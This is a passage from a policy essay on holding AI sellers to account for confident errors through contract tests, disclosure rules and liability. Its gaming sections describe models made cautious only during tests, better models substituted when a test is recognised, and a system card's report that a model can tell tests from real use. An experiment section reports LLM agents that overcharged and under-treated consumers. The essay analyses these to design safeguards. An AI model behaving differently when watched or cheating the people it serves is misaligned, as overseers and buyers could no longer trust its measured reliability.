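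The first method gives no credit for any quality the agency leaves out of its minimum standard, so it is a small-scale example of the market claim. EU and British law let buyers weigh quality against price and largely choose the weights themselves. These rules don't show how often buyers pay more for a model that makes fewer confident errors.

### Drafting the requirement

The insurer could write its own requirement in eight steps:

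1. **State the price of error and the price of abstention.** Suppose a wrong answer costs $5 and passing a query to staff costs $0.50.
2. **Choose a confidence threshold.** An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $5, which is less than $0.50 only if *p* is above 90%. In general, the threshold is 1 − (price of abstention ÷ price of error).
3. **Set a maximum error rate among answered questions.** This has to be well below 10%. If 10% of answers were wrong, the errors would cost as much as sending every one of those questions to staff. The insurer chooses 5%.
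4. **Set a minimum share answered.** At a 5% error rate, each answer costs $0.25 in errors and saves $0.50 in staff time. If the insurer needs to save $15 per 100 queries to cover the price and upkeep of the system, the assistant must answer at least 60 of them.
5. **Test on the buyer's own unseen questions.** Past queries work well, provided the seller hasn't had access to them.
6. **Fix the version.** The contract should name the exact model, its host, its numerical precision, its effort setting and any hidden instructions, because changing any of these can change how often it guesses.
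7. **Test again after every change, and at regular intervals.** Audits of which model is answering can supplement this, but don't measure its errors.
8. **Attach a remedy.** It should reflect the buyer's loss and not the seller's bill.

The saving in steps 3 and 4 follows a simple formula. If *s* is the share answered, *r* the error rate among answers, *A* the price of abstention and *E* the price of error, then:

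saving per query = *s* × (*A* − *r* × *E*)

The last step matters most with cheap models. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 queries a month, answers 6,000 and gets 8% of those wrong instead of 5%. The 180 extra errors cost the insurer $900. The month's tokens on GPT-6 Luna cost about $2, so a refund of the token bill would be almost worthless. A developer selling at list price is unlikely to accept a $900 penalty. A company that builds the assistant and charges for the whole service might accept it, but would raise its price to cover the risk.

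A buyer can't always keep the version it tested. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the GSA clause, contractors are to use reasonable efforts to give the government access to a replacement before the old model is retired, with at least 30 days of access for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor need only pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access. Zava, who writes about running AI in businesses, recommends that private buyers copy the testing period and keep their own set of tests. OpenAI was due to shut its testing service on the day the Claude model retired, so a customer that relied on both could have lost them at once.

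### How many questions to ask

If 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong, the chance that it gets *n* in a row right is 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59. A run of 59 right answers therefore shows with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5%. For any other limit *r*, the number needed is:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *r*), rounded up

This is roughly 3 ÷ *r*, so a limit of 1% requires 299 answers without an error.

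A test that allows no errors is hard on good assistants too. One that is wrong only 2% of the time would get 59 answers right in a row just 30% of the time. The buyer can allow some errors if it marks more answers, without making it easier for an assistant with a 5% error rate to pass:

| Errors allowed | Answers needed | Chance that an assistant with a 2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
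| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |

These figures count answers, not questions. To get 208 answers from an assistant that answers 60% of the time, the insurer has to ask about 347 questions. Its contract could say:

> The buyer will test the system on 347 randomly chosen past queries, in the configuration its customers use. The system passes if it gives at least 208 usable answers and no more than five of the first 208 are wrong.

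An assistant whose true answer rate is 60% would meet the first condition only about half the time, but one with a true rate of 65% would almost always meet it. A staff member would need about ten hours to mark 208 answers at three minutes each.

The buyer must choose the number of questions before the test starts. If it plans on 59 but extends the test to 93 after seeing one error, an assistant with a 5% error rate has about a 7.5% chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of 5%.

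The questions also need to be a random sample of the ones customers ask. Testing 59 rewordings of one question about deductibles reveals little more than testing the original alone. If the insurer wants a separate limit for flood claims, it needs at least 59 answers about floods, since the overall average could be good even if the flood answers are poor.

### How a seller could pass without deserving to

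A seller can improve its odds of passing a badly designed test by having its model skip questions, even if the model cannot identify which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a contract requires an observed error rate of 5% or less on 100 questions, with no minimum number of answers, and the model is wrong 10% of the time. If it answers every question, it has about a 6% chance of passing. If it answers only ten, chosen at random, it passes when all ten are right, which happens 35% of the time. Requiring a minimum of 208 answers removes this advantage.

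An assistant can also avoid being wrong by being vague. "Cover for flooding may depend on your policy" is true, but it doesn't help the policyholder, so the contract should count such replies as abstentions.

A seller could make its assistant cautious for the test and relax it afterwards. The insurer can easily check for this by counting abstentions in live use, which doesn't require marking any answers. If the assistant declined 38% of test questions but only 15% of similar live ones, it is probably guessing more.

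A seller that recognises the test can also answer it with a better model, as a dishonest host might during an audit. At the prices used earlier, answering all 347 questions with Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Luna would cost less than $3. Even if the questions are secret, the seller could recognise the test from a special test account or a burst of several hundred queries.

The GSA clause deals with part of this problem by letting the government test the system as its own users receive it. Both earlier drafts also let the government keep its test questions secret (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), classed the questions as government data, which would help stop a contractor from training its next model on them. But the final clause also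 calls for contractors to make their best efforts to provide tools for automated testing, and a contractor may be able to see when its tool is being used.

The safest test is to grade a random sample of answers the assistant has already given real customers. The seller can't treat those queries differently, because nobody has chosen them yet when the assistant answers. This works only after the contract has begun, so a buyer still needs the earlier test to choose a seller.

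### An auction with a quality threshold

A buyer could also make sellers compete for each query and require a minimum quality. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes such a system. It resembles "lowest price technically acceptable", except that the platform measures quality itself as it runs.

For each query, the auction works like this:

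1. Every provider bids a price for answering the next query, before seeing it.
2. The platform rules out providers whose past answers have scored too low. A provider stays in if its average score plus a margin for chance reaches the buyer's threshold.
3. The lowest remaining bid wins, with some allowance for providers that have had few queries.
4. The winner receives roughly the second-lowest bid, not its own.
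5. The platform grades the answer from 0 to 1 and updates the winner's average.

The second-price rule gives providers a reason to bid what they expect an answer to cost them. Suppose an answer costs one provider 1 cent and its only qualified rival bids 4 cents. The first provider receives 4 cents whether it bids 1 cent or 3, so it gains nothing by bidding above its cost. If it bid 5 cents, it would lose a profitable query. If the rival bid half a cent instead, the provider could win only by bidding below its cost and taking a loss.

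The platform also gives some queries to providers it hasn't tried enough and pays them the maximum price. Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that, with high probability, nearly all queries eventually go to the cheapest qualified provider if providers bid their estimated costs. The average payment approaches the second-cheapest qualified provider's cost.

They tested the design on simulated providers, each running a small Llama or Qwen model, with 70,000 queries per run. They assumed each provider's list price was 25% above its cost. The table compares payments under the auction at the end of the runs with the lowest list price among qualified providers.

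| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 9 | 4 |
| Share of right answers required | 76.4% | 14.5% |
| Providers that qualified | 3 | 2 |
| Queries going to the cheapest qualified provider | 96% | 97% |
| Payment, leaving out trial queries | 37% higher | 12% lower |
| Payment, including trial queries | 51% higher | 10% lower |
| Payment the auction would eventually approach | 71% higher | 6% lower |

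In the auction, the cost of the winner's nearest qualified rival sets the price. Users paid less on GPQA because the two qualified providers had similar costs, and more on GSM8K because the winner's nearest qualified rival had much higher costs. A seller with one list price for all tasks can't charge more only on tasks where it has no close rival, but the auction raises the price on those tasks automatically.

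A stricter threshold can therefore raise the price by ruling out cheap models and by leaving fewer providers to compete. If only one provider qualifies, it receives the maximum price for every query. This could easily happen when a buyer demands a very low guessing rate, since few capable models have one.

### Scoring self-assessment in the auction

The experiments gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an abstention also scored 0, the auction would reward guessing in the same way as an ordinary accuracy test. The insurer could instead give 1 for a right answer, 0.95 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, and require an average of at least 0.95. If the assistant answers a share *s* of queries and gets a share *r* of those answers wrong, the condition is:

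*s* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*) × 0.95 ≥ 0.95

For any assistant that answers at least some queries, this simplifies to *r* ≤ 5%, the insurer's maximum error rate. An assistant that declines every query would score exactly 0.95 and pass, so the insurer needs a second score that gives 1 for answering and 0 for declining and must average at least 0.6. Rontogiannis and colleagues extend their theory to several scores with separate thresholds, so the auction could use both.

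If the providers state their confidence, the platform could use 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. It couldn't use AUROC in the same way, because the platform scores answers one at a time and AUROC can only be computed over a set of answers.

The harder problem is the number of queries. The platform's margin for chance, with *N* providers, *m* graded queries for the provider in question and a permitted failure probability δ, is:

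√[ln(2π²*Nm*² ÷ 3δ) ÷ 2*m*]

In the GPQA experiment, the platform took about 11,000 queries to rule out a model that was 3.7 percentage points below the threshold. Abstentions make the gaps smaller. An assistant that answers 60% of queries and gets 8% of those answers wrong would average 0.932, which is 0.018 below the insurer's threshold. With four providers and a δ of 5%, the formula implies that the platform would need to grade about 43,000 of that assistant's responses to rule it out.

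The auction also requires a way to tell which answers are right. Rontogiannis and colleagues recommend it for large volumes of similar work that software can grade reliably, such as code with automated tests. If the grader were a language model that marked confident errors as correct, the auction would send more work to the providers that made those errors.

But a buyer that can grade every answer immediately has less need for self-assessment, because it can discard the wrong ones. Self-assessment matters most for questions that take an expert to grade, such as whether a policy covers a flood. If the insurer's staff graded one response in 50, collecting 43,000 grades for a single provider would take about 18 years at 10,000 queries a month. The fixed test of 208 answers is far more practical for this kind of work.

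## Requiring sellers to disclose reliability

A contract protects only the buyer who signs it. A household using a free chatbot can't negotiate one, and few small firms will grade 208 answers before choosing a model. A disclosure rule would require the seller to measure reliability once and publish the result. How much buyers would learn from it depends on what sellers already publish.

### What developers publish now

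Anthropic and OpenAI release system cards with their major models. A system card is a long report on how a model did in tests of its safety and behaviour. Anthropic's cards for its expensive models cover self-assessment in some detail. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a separate chapter on honesty, with one section on factual questions and another on false premises. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported finding a surprising number of cases in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure".

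Cheaper models get less attention in reliability disclosures. Anthropic described hallucination in its mid-priced Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over the previous version. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5, then its cheapest current model, lists six subjects of safety testing, which don't include factual accuracy. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for the far more expensive Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic later used that card to report the shares of correct, unsure and incorrect answers, with Haiku 4.5 included for comparison. A Haiku buyer would have had to look in another product's documents to find these figures. When Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, the comparison table in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) opened with scores for office work and computer use.

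OpenAI has published error rates for some cheap models, such as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, whose errors Kalai and colleagues cite from its 2025 system cards. In 2026, OpenAI issued one system card for all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the cheapest. That card helps Luna buyers only where it reports Luna's results separately.

Google has tended to advertise accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite its Gemini 3 launch post as an example of a developer using accuracy as the headline result on SimpleQA, which isn't what the test's creators intended. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience at the time, 54%, along with a hallucination rate of 88%, which Artificial Analysis measured.

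The effort setting makes published results harder to use. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting because that reflects the vast majority of use, while many of Artificial Analysis's headline results are for maximum effort. The same model can be a very different product at these two settings. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked the model for the same drawing at each setting. The drawing cost 0.09 cents and took 7 seconds at low effort, compared with 3.38 cents and over five minutes at maximum effort.

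### What the leading ranking rewards

Many buyers will look at a ranking instead of a system card. VentureBeat reported that version 4 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gave a weight of 6.25% each to accuracy and to avoiding hallucinations on AA-Omniscience. The index now gives 10% to accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucinations.

The change makes guessing more attractive. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of *h*. If it answers one more question that it would have declined, its index score rises on average only if its chance of being right is above:

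1 ÷ [2 × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)]

The 2 is the weight on accuracy divided by the weight on avoiding hallucinations, and in version 4 it would have been 1. This change lowers the break-even chance from 83% to 53% for a model with 30% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate.

The formula also gives an odd result for very accurate models. For Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% accuracy and a 57% hallucination rate, the break-even chance is above 100%, so even a right answer to a question it used to decline would slightly lower its index score. This happens because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right. Each extra right answer shrinks that group and makes the existing errors a larger share of it. A regulator shouldn't copy this measure into a disclosure rule.

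Elsewhere in the index, a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer. Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the weight to HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. The test prompts each model for a confidence score, but the index counts only whether the answer is right. Suppose a cautious model declines 200 of the 1,000 questions and would have guessed 40 of them correctly. It scores 0.4 index points lower than if it had guessed, and would have to cut its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience by 8 percentage points to make up the difference.

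Even in an index for finance work, Artificial Analysis gives 5% of the weight to avoiding hallucinations, which it describes as avoiding invented figures or citations. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, any piece of work that contains a material hallucination scores zero, but that benchmark isn't part of the Intelligence Index.

### Why good sellers may stay silent

There is an old argument in economics that sellers will disclose quality without a law. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that sellers of good products should disclose their quality voluntarily, which forces nearly all other sellers to do the same.

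Suppose five models are worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 a month to a buyer who can't tell them apart. The buyer offers the average, $30. The sellers of the $40 and $50 models do better by proving what their models are worth. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has one of the other three and offers $20, so the seller of the $30 model discloses too. The offer falls to $15, the seller of the $20 model discloses, and the buyer knows that the only seller still silent has the $10 model.

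The argument requires disclosure to be cheap and easy to verify. If proving quality costs each seller $12, the $50 and $40 sellers still disclose, and the offer to the rest falls to $20. But the $30 seller would keep only $18 after disclosing, so it stays silent, as do the two below it. Boyan Jovanovic analysed this case in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and argued against subsidising disclosure, because in his model it mostly moves money between sellers. Disclosure about self-assessment also prevents losses, because a buyer who knows a model's error rate can decide which answers to check.

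Buyers must also treat silence as bad news. If the buyer in the example keeps offering $30 to every silent seller, the $10 and $20 sellers have no reason to disclose. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that films which studios withheld from critics before release earned 10–30% more than comparable films, which suggests that many filmgoers didn't take the missing reviews as a warning. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that players in a laboratory game weren't suspicious enough when they received no report about a hidden number.

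A seller that discloses nothing may also not have run the test. A host that quantizes an open model may not know whether this makes the model guess more, and a buyer can't tell whether the host doesn't know or is hiding the result. A rule that requires the test stops sellers from using ignorance as an excuse.

### What restaurant grades achieved

The standard evidence for mandatory disclosure comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80–89 a B and 70–79 a C. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to them. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by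 20% relative to the rest of California.

The last figure made the study famous, but later research didn't support it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Using the same method, they found similar improvements in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

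The re-analysis is about illness, so it does not affect the evidence that diners responded to the grades. But inspection scores can rise because kitchens are cleaner or because inspectors are more lenient. Jin and Leslie noticed that scores bunched at 90, the minimum for an A. Under a disclosure rule for AI, published error rates could similarly improve while customers receive as many wrong answers as before. To check whether the rule reduced wrong answers, a regulator would have to count errors in real use before and after it took effect, and compare them with errors in a market without the rule.

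### What European law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closest to making sellers publish how accurate their systems are. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use to declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover the accuracy a user can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it.

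These duties bind the provider, normally the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. They apply to listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, and to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that tells policyholders whether they are covered for floods is probably outside the list. Articles 13 and 15 don't apply to a developer just because another company's high-risk system runs on its model. But Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information the developer will supply, so the provider can ask for error rates when they negotiate that agreement.

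Neither article mentions calibration or abstention, but they can reasonably be read to cover both. The provider must explain in its technical file why its metrics suit the system, and accuracy alone is a poor metric for a system that shows a confidence figure or sometimes declines to answer. Where applicable, the instructions must also help users interpret the output, which arguably includes explaining what "80% confident" means. But the provider chooses the metrics. It could declare 90% accuracy and give customers no way to tell which 10% of answers are wrong, and the wording gives a regulator little basis to object.

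The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Since August 2025, Article 53 has separately required developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested the model, including the results, and to give these documents to regulators on request. Developers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The minimum they must provide to those companies includes the model's architecture, input formats and licence, but not an error rate. For the general public, the article requires only a summary of the training content. Regulators can therefore obtain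 better evidence about a model's reliability than its customers can.

The European Commission could narrow that gap without a new law. Article 15 directs it to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and "any other relevant performance metrics", which could include a standard test of how well a model recognizes its own limits.

### Outside auditors in the United States

The latest American commitments concern auditing. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards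 for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are due.

None of the commitments Reuters describes requires a company to tell customers how often its models guess. The commitments also don't cover DeepSeek, which makes some of the most popular cheap models, or most of the companies that host open models.

The auditors could still confirm that a published error rate came from the product on sale, which outside testers of closed models can't do.

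### A disclosure a buyer could use

A useful disclosure would first identify the model version, the host, the numerical precision, the effort setting and any other model that may answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows why the last item matters. When Anthropic's filters flagged a prompt in the company's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

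For each effort setting on sale, the seller would then report results on questions it hadn't seen before:

1. The share of questions answered, and the share of those answers that were wrong, with no scoring rule in the prompt. This is how most customers will use the model.
2. The same two figures with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, the open-rubric penalties that Kalai and colleagues used.
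3. The error rate among the 80%, 60% and 40% of answers with the highest confidence. This is for buyers who set their own cut-off, since many models hardly respond to a stated penalty.

At the insurer's earlier costs of $5 per wrong answer and 50 cents per declined query, its 90% confidence threshold corresponds to a penalty of 9. The table shows part of a disclosure for a hypothetical cheap model. The last column is the insurer's own calculation of how much it would save compared with sending every query to staff, before subtracting computing costs.

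| Effort | Stated penalty | Questions answered | Given answers that were wrong | Saving per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 80% | 21% | −$44 |
| Low | 9 | 60% | 12% | −$6 |
| High | 1 | 85% | 14% | −$17 |
| High | 9 | 65% | 5% | $16 |

Only the option in the last row is worth buying. If high effort added 3 cents to each query, about what Willison's drawing cost at the maximum setting, the insurer would still save about $13. A buyer who saw only accuracy would lose money by choosing the third row, where the model gets 73% of all questions right, over the fourth, where it gets 62% right.

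A test with 3,000 hidden questions, as many as the current AA-Omniscience has, would measure the 5% error rate in the last row to within about one percentage point. That is precise enough to tell the rows apart, but the insurer would still need to test the model on its own policies before signing.

### How sellers could game it

Test questions don't stay secret for long, because a developer that runs its own model receives every question the tester asks and could train the next version on them. Publishing some of the questions helps detect some of this training. When version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience came out, Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions and found almost no difference (a correlation of 0.991 and an average gap of 0.2 points). If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably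 trained on the public ones. This comparison can't catch a developer that has trained on the private questions too, so the tester needs new questions for each round.

A model might also become cautious only when tested. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reported that the model seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, although this has had only a modest effect on its behaviour so far. Stated penalties make a test especially easy to recognise, which is one reason to require results without them. An auditor, like the insurer, could also compare how often the model abstains in tests and in real use.

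The marking also needs protection from bias. Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to mark AA-Omniscience, so one seller's model grades its rivals' models. For its office-work test, it uses a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce this kind of bias. An official test should use a panel like this and have people check a sample of the marks.

Sellers may also neglect whatever the disclosure leaves out. Susan Feng Lu found in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (2012) that American nursing homes improved on the measures they had to publish and got worse on others. Similarly, if sellers had to publish only a score on obscure facts, their models could get worse at reading documents faithfully. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card already has separate tests for factual hallucinations and for hallucinations about the user's input, and an official test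 should include both.

### What it would cost small sellers

The test is cheap to run. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 testing four expensive models, or about $700 per model. That covered five scoring conditions, with two answers to every question and a consistency check. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, 3,000 questions with 200 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens each would cost about $3. All five conditions would cost $15, and repeating them at five effort settings would cost less than $80.

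Writing the questions is the expensive part. If each takes an expert half an hour at $60 an hour, 3,000 questions cost $90,000. OpenAI could afford its own set, but a small host couldn't, like the $30 seller who finds disclosure too expensive. If one independent body ran a shared test, small hosts wouldn't have to pay for their own questions, and the results would be comparable across sellers.

The duty to disclose should fall on whoever bills for the answers. A researcher who releases a free model has no customers to inform and doesn't control how others run it. The host decides whether to quantize the model and which effort settings to offer, so the host should report on the version it sells. Even a host with 50 models would pay at most about $4,000 in computing per round if its prices were like Luna's.

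### Whether buyers would notice

Los Angeles diners saw a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window as they chose where to eat. A figure deep inside a system card won't influence customers in the same way, so sellers would have to show the error rate and the share of questions answered beside the price per token. Platforms such as OpenRouter could let customers sort by either figure. Numbers would be better than letter grades, which give sellers a reason to do just enough for an A.

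Business buyers would probably use reliability figures, since they already compare prices to a fraction of a cent. Most households wouldn't, and people using free ChatGPT don't choose between models at posted prices. Improvements that business customers demand may not reach these users.

A developer can sell businesses a model at a reliable high-effort setting and give free users the same model at low effort. The disclosure rule should therefore cover the default setting of every free product. Few users would read the disclosures, but journalists and rival companies would, and a developer might not want them to find that its free product guesses twice as often as its paid one.

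## Using liability to make sellers bear the cost of confident errors

A user who has never seen a model's error rate can still sue over a wrong answer. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can therefore give a seller a reason to prevent confident errors even if its customers can't spot them. The strength of this incentive depends on how many errors lead to a payment.

### When a check costs less than the claims it prevents

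In the earlier example of the insurer's assistant on GPT-6 Luna, the sampling check added $0.00155 to each query and stopped 6 of the 10 errors in every 100 answers. The computing therefore costs about 2.6 cents per error stopped. If a paid claim costs the insurer $1,000, the check covers its computing cost as long as at least one stopped error in about 39,000 would have led to a claim:

$1,000 ÷ ($0.00155 ÷ 0.06) = 38,700

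If *q* is the chance that an error leads to a paid claim and *L* is the cost of that claim, including legal fees, the check pays for itself when *q* × *L* is at least its cost per error stopped. A seller who expects too few claims to reach that point saves money by skipping the check and paying the claims.

Stopping each error costs $0.90, including staff time for the flagged queries. At that cost, the insurer breaks even only if about one in 1,100 stopped errors would have led to a claim.

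### Why most errors never become claims

Suppose one wrong answer in 50 costs a customer $1,000, one in ten of those customers traces the loss to the assistant, one in 20 of those makes a claim, and half of the claims succeed. Then only one error in 20,000 leads to a payment (50 × 10 × 20 × 2). Zellinger and Thomson estimated that doctors face one lawsuit per 1,500 misdiagnoses.

At one in 20,000, each error costs the insurer 5 cents on average but its customers $20. Five cents is enough to justify the computing but not the staff time, so the insurer would skip a check that costs it $0.90 and saves its customers $20.

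One remedy is to multiply the damages. In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that if an injurer pays for only a fraction of the harm it causes, courts should raise the award to make up the difference. Here, only one harmful error in 400 leads to a payment, so the award for a $1,000 loss would have to be $400,000. To justify that sum, a court would need a reliable estimate of how many errors go undetected.

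Where courts accept disclaimers, even fewer claims succeed. Harm to third parties is even harder to trace. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record, the applicant may never learn why the employer chose someone else. The applicant has no contract with the seller and no chance to compare models, so liability may be the only protection.

Some sellers couldn't pay the damages if they lost a lawsuit, a problem Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A small model host with $50,000 in assets loses no more from a $1 million claim than from a $50,000 one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger loss. Lawmakers can respond by requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

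### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a seller pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it took reasonable care.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The insurer's check costs $0.90 per stopped error and prevents $20 of harm, so an insurer that left it out would clearly be negligent under this test.

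Under negligence, an insurer that does run the check owes nothing for the 4 errors per 100 queries that get through, so its total cost is $5.41 per 100 queries. Under strict liability, it would also pay $80 for those errors if every injured customer recovered in full. Having staff answer all 100 queries would cost $50, so if staff made no mistakes, the insurer would stop using the assistant. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) makes the general point that both rules lead people to take care, but only strict liability also leads them to consider whether the activity is worth its remaining risks.

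Negligence also requires a court to decide how much self-assessment is reasonable. If the court relies on normal industry practice and all sellers leave out self-assessment, it will treat leaving it out as reasonable. American courts can require more than normal practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had radios at the time.

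### The developer and the deploying business

In the insurer's case, either the developer that trained the model or the insurer that put it on a website could be liable. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, but here both companies can help prevent errors. The developer can train self-assessment into a model once for all its customers. The insurer knows what an error costs, chooses the model and the confidence cut-off, and can test the assistant on its own policies.

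Making only the developer liable would fit badly with per-token pricing. If claims averaged 5 cents per error and 10% of answers were wrong, expected claims would be half a cent per answer, 25 times what OpenAI charges for a short Luna answer. OpenAI can't tell from the tokens which answers carry that risk, so it might have to raise prices for all uses, including recipes and homework help, or forbid its customers to use Luna for insurance advice.

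Making only the insurer pay targets the risk better and gives the insurer a reason to measure confident errors and pay more for models that make fewer. Liability would then create some of the informed buyers the market lacks. But the insurer can choose only among the models on sale, and it may be too small to influence how developers train them.

### An experiment with language-model agents

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested a liability rule in simulated markets where sellers know more than buyers. Each market had four sellers, called experts, and four consumers, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

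Each consumer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts could tell which. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems. The experts posted a price for each treatment, and every consumer then chose an expert or stayed out. A solved problem was worth 10 to the consumer, an unsolved one was worth nothing, and staying out was worth 1.6.

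The researchers compared three sets of rules. With no rule, experts could give either treatment and charge either price. With verifiable treatment, they had to charge for the treatment they gave. With liability, they had to solve the consumer's problem, but could still charge the higher price for the cheap treatment. The researchers also varied the experts' instructions, and ran 50 single-round markets for each combination. The table shows how many consumers chose an expert:

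| Experts' instructions | No rule | Verifiable treatment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | None | All | All |
| Maximise own profit | None | None | All |
| Care only about fairness | None | None | All |
| Maximise the combined payoff | Nearly all | All | All |

Experts with no stated goal charged an average of about 8 for the expensive treatment, both with no rule and under liability. With no rule, they always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. A consumer would have lost 3 on average (0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3), so it made sense to stay out of the market. Under liability, a consumer who paid the same price was guaranteed a solution and gained 2. The experts kept most of the gain, and they still overcharged when they could.

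Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without the liability rule. Prices fell and most consumers took part, but the experts kept cheating. Experts with no stated goal planned to under-treat nearly every big problem when consumers couldn't recognise individual experts from one round to the next, and 87% of big problems when they could. In an earlier experiment with people, the figures were 73% and 64%. The consumer agents mostly looked for low prices and overlooked the incentives those prices gave the experts. Businesses that let AI agents choose their suppliers might therefore make quality that buyers can't see even less profitable.

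The experiment shows the effect of perfect compliance rather than of lawsuits. Under the rule, experts could not leave a problem unsolved, so no consumer had to notice a failure, prove it or collect damages. The experts also couldn't decline a case, so the results don't show whether liability improves abstention.

### What courts have decided about false chatbot statements

The clearest award for a chatbot's confident error is a small one, from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website said the airline didn't accept such requests after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada negligent. It rejected the airline's suggestion that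 the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so the decision doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

A German appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result about a beauty clinic whose chatbot called its two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court held the doctors responsible, whatever data the chatbot had learned from. A consumer organisation brought the case under unfair-competition law. Such lawsuits partly solve the tracing problem, because an organisation can look for false statements itself instead of waiting for an injured customer.

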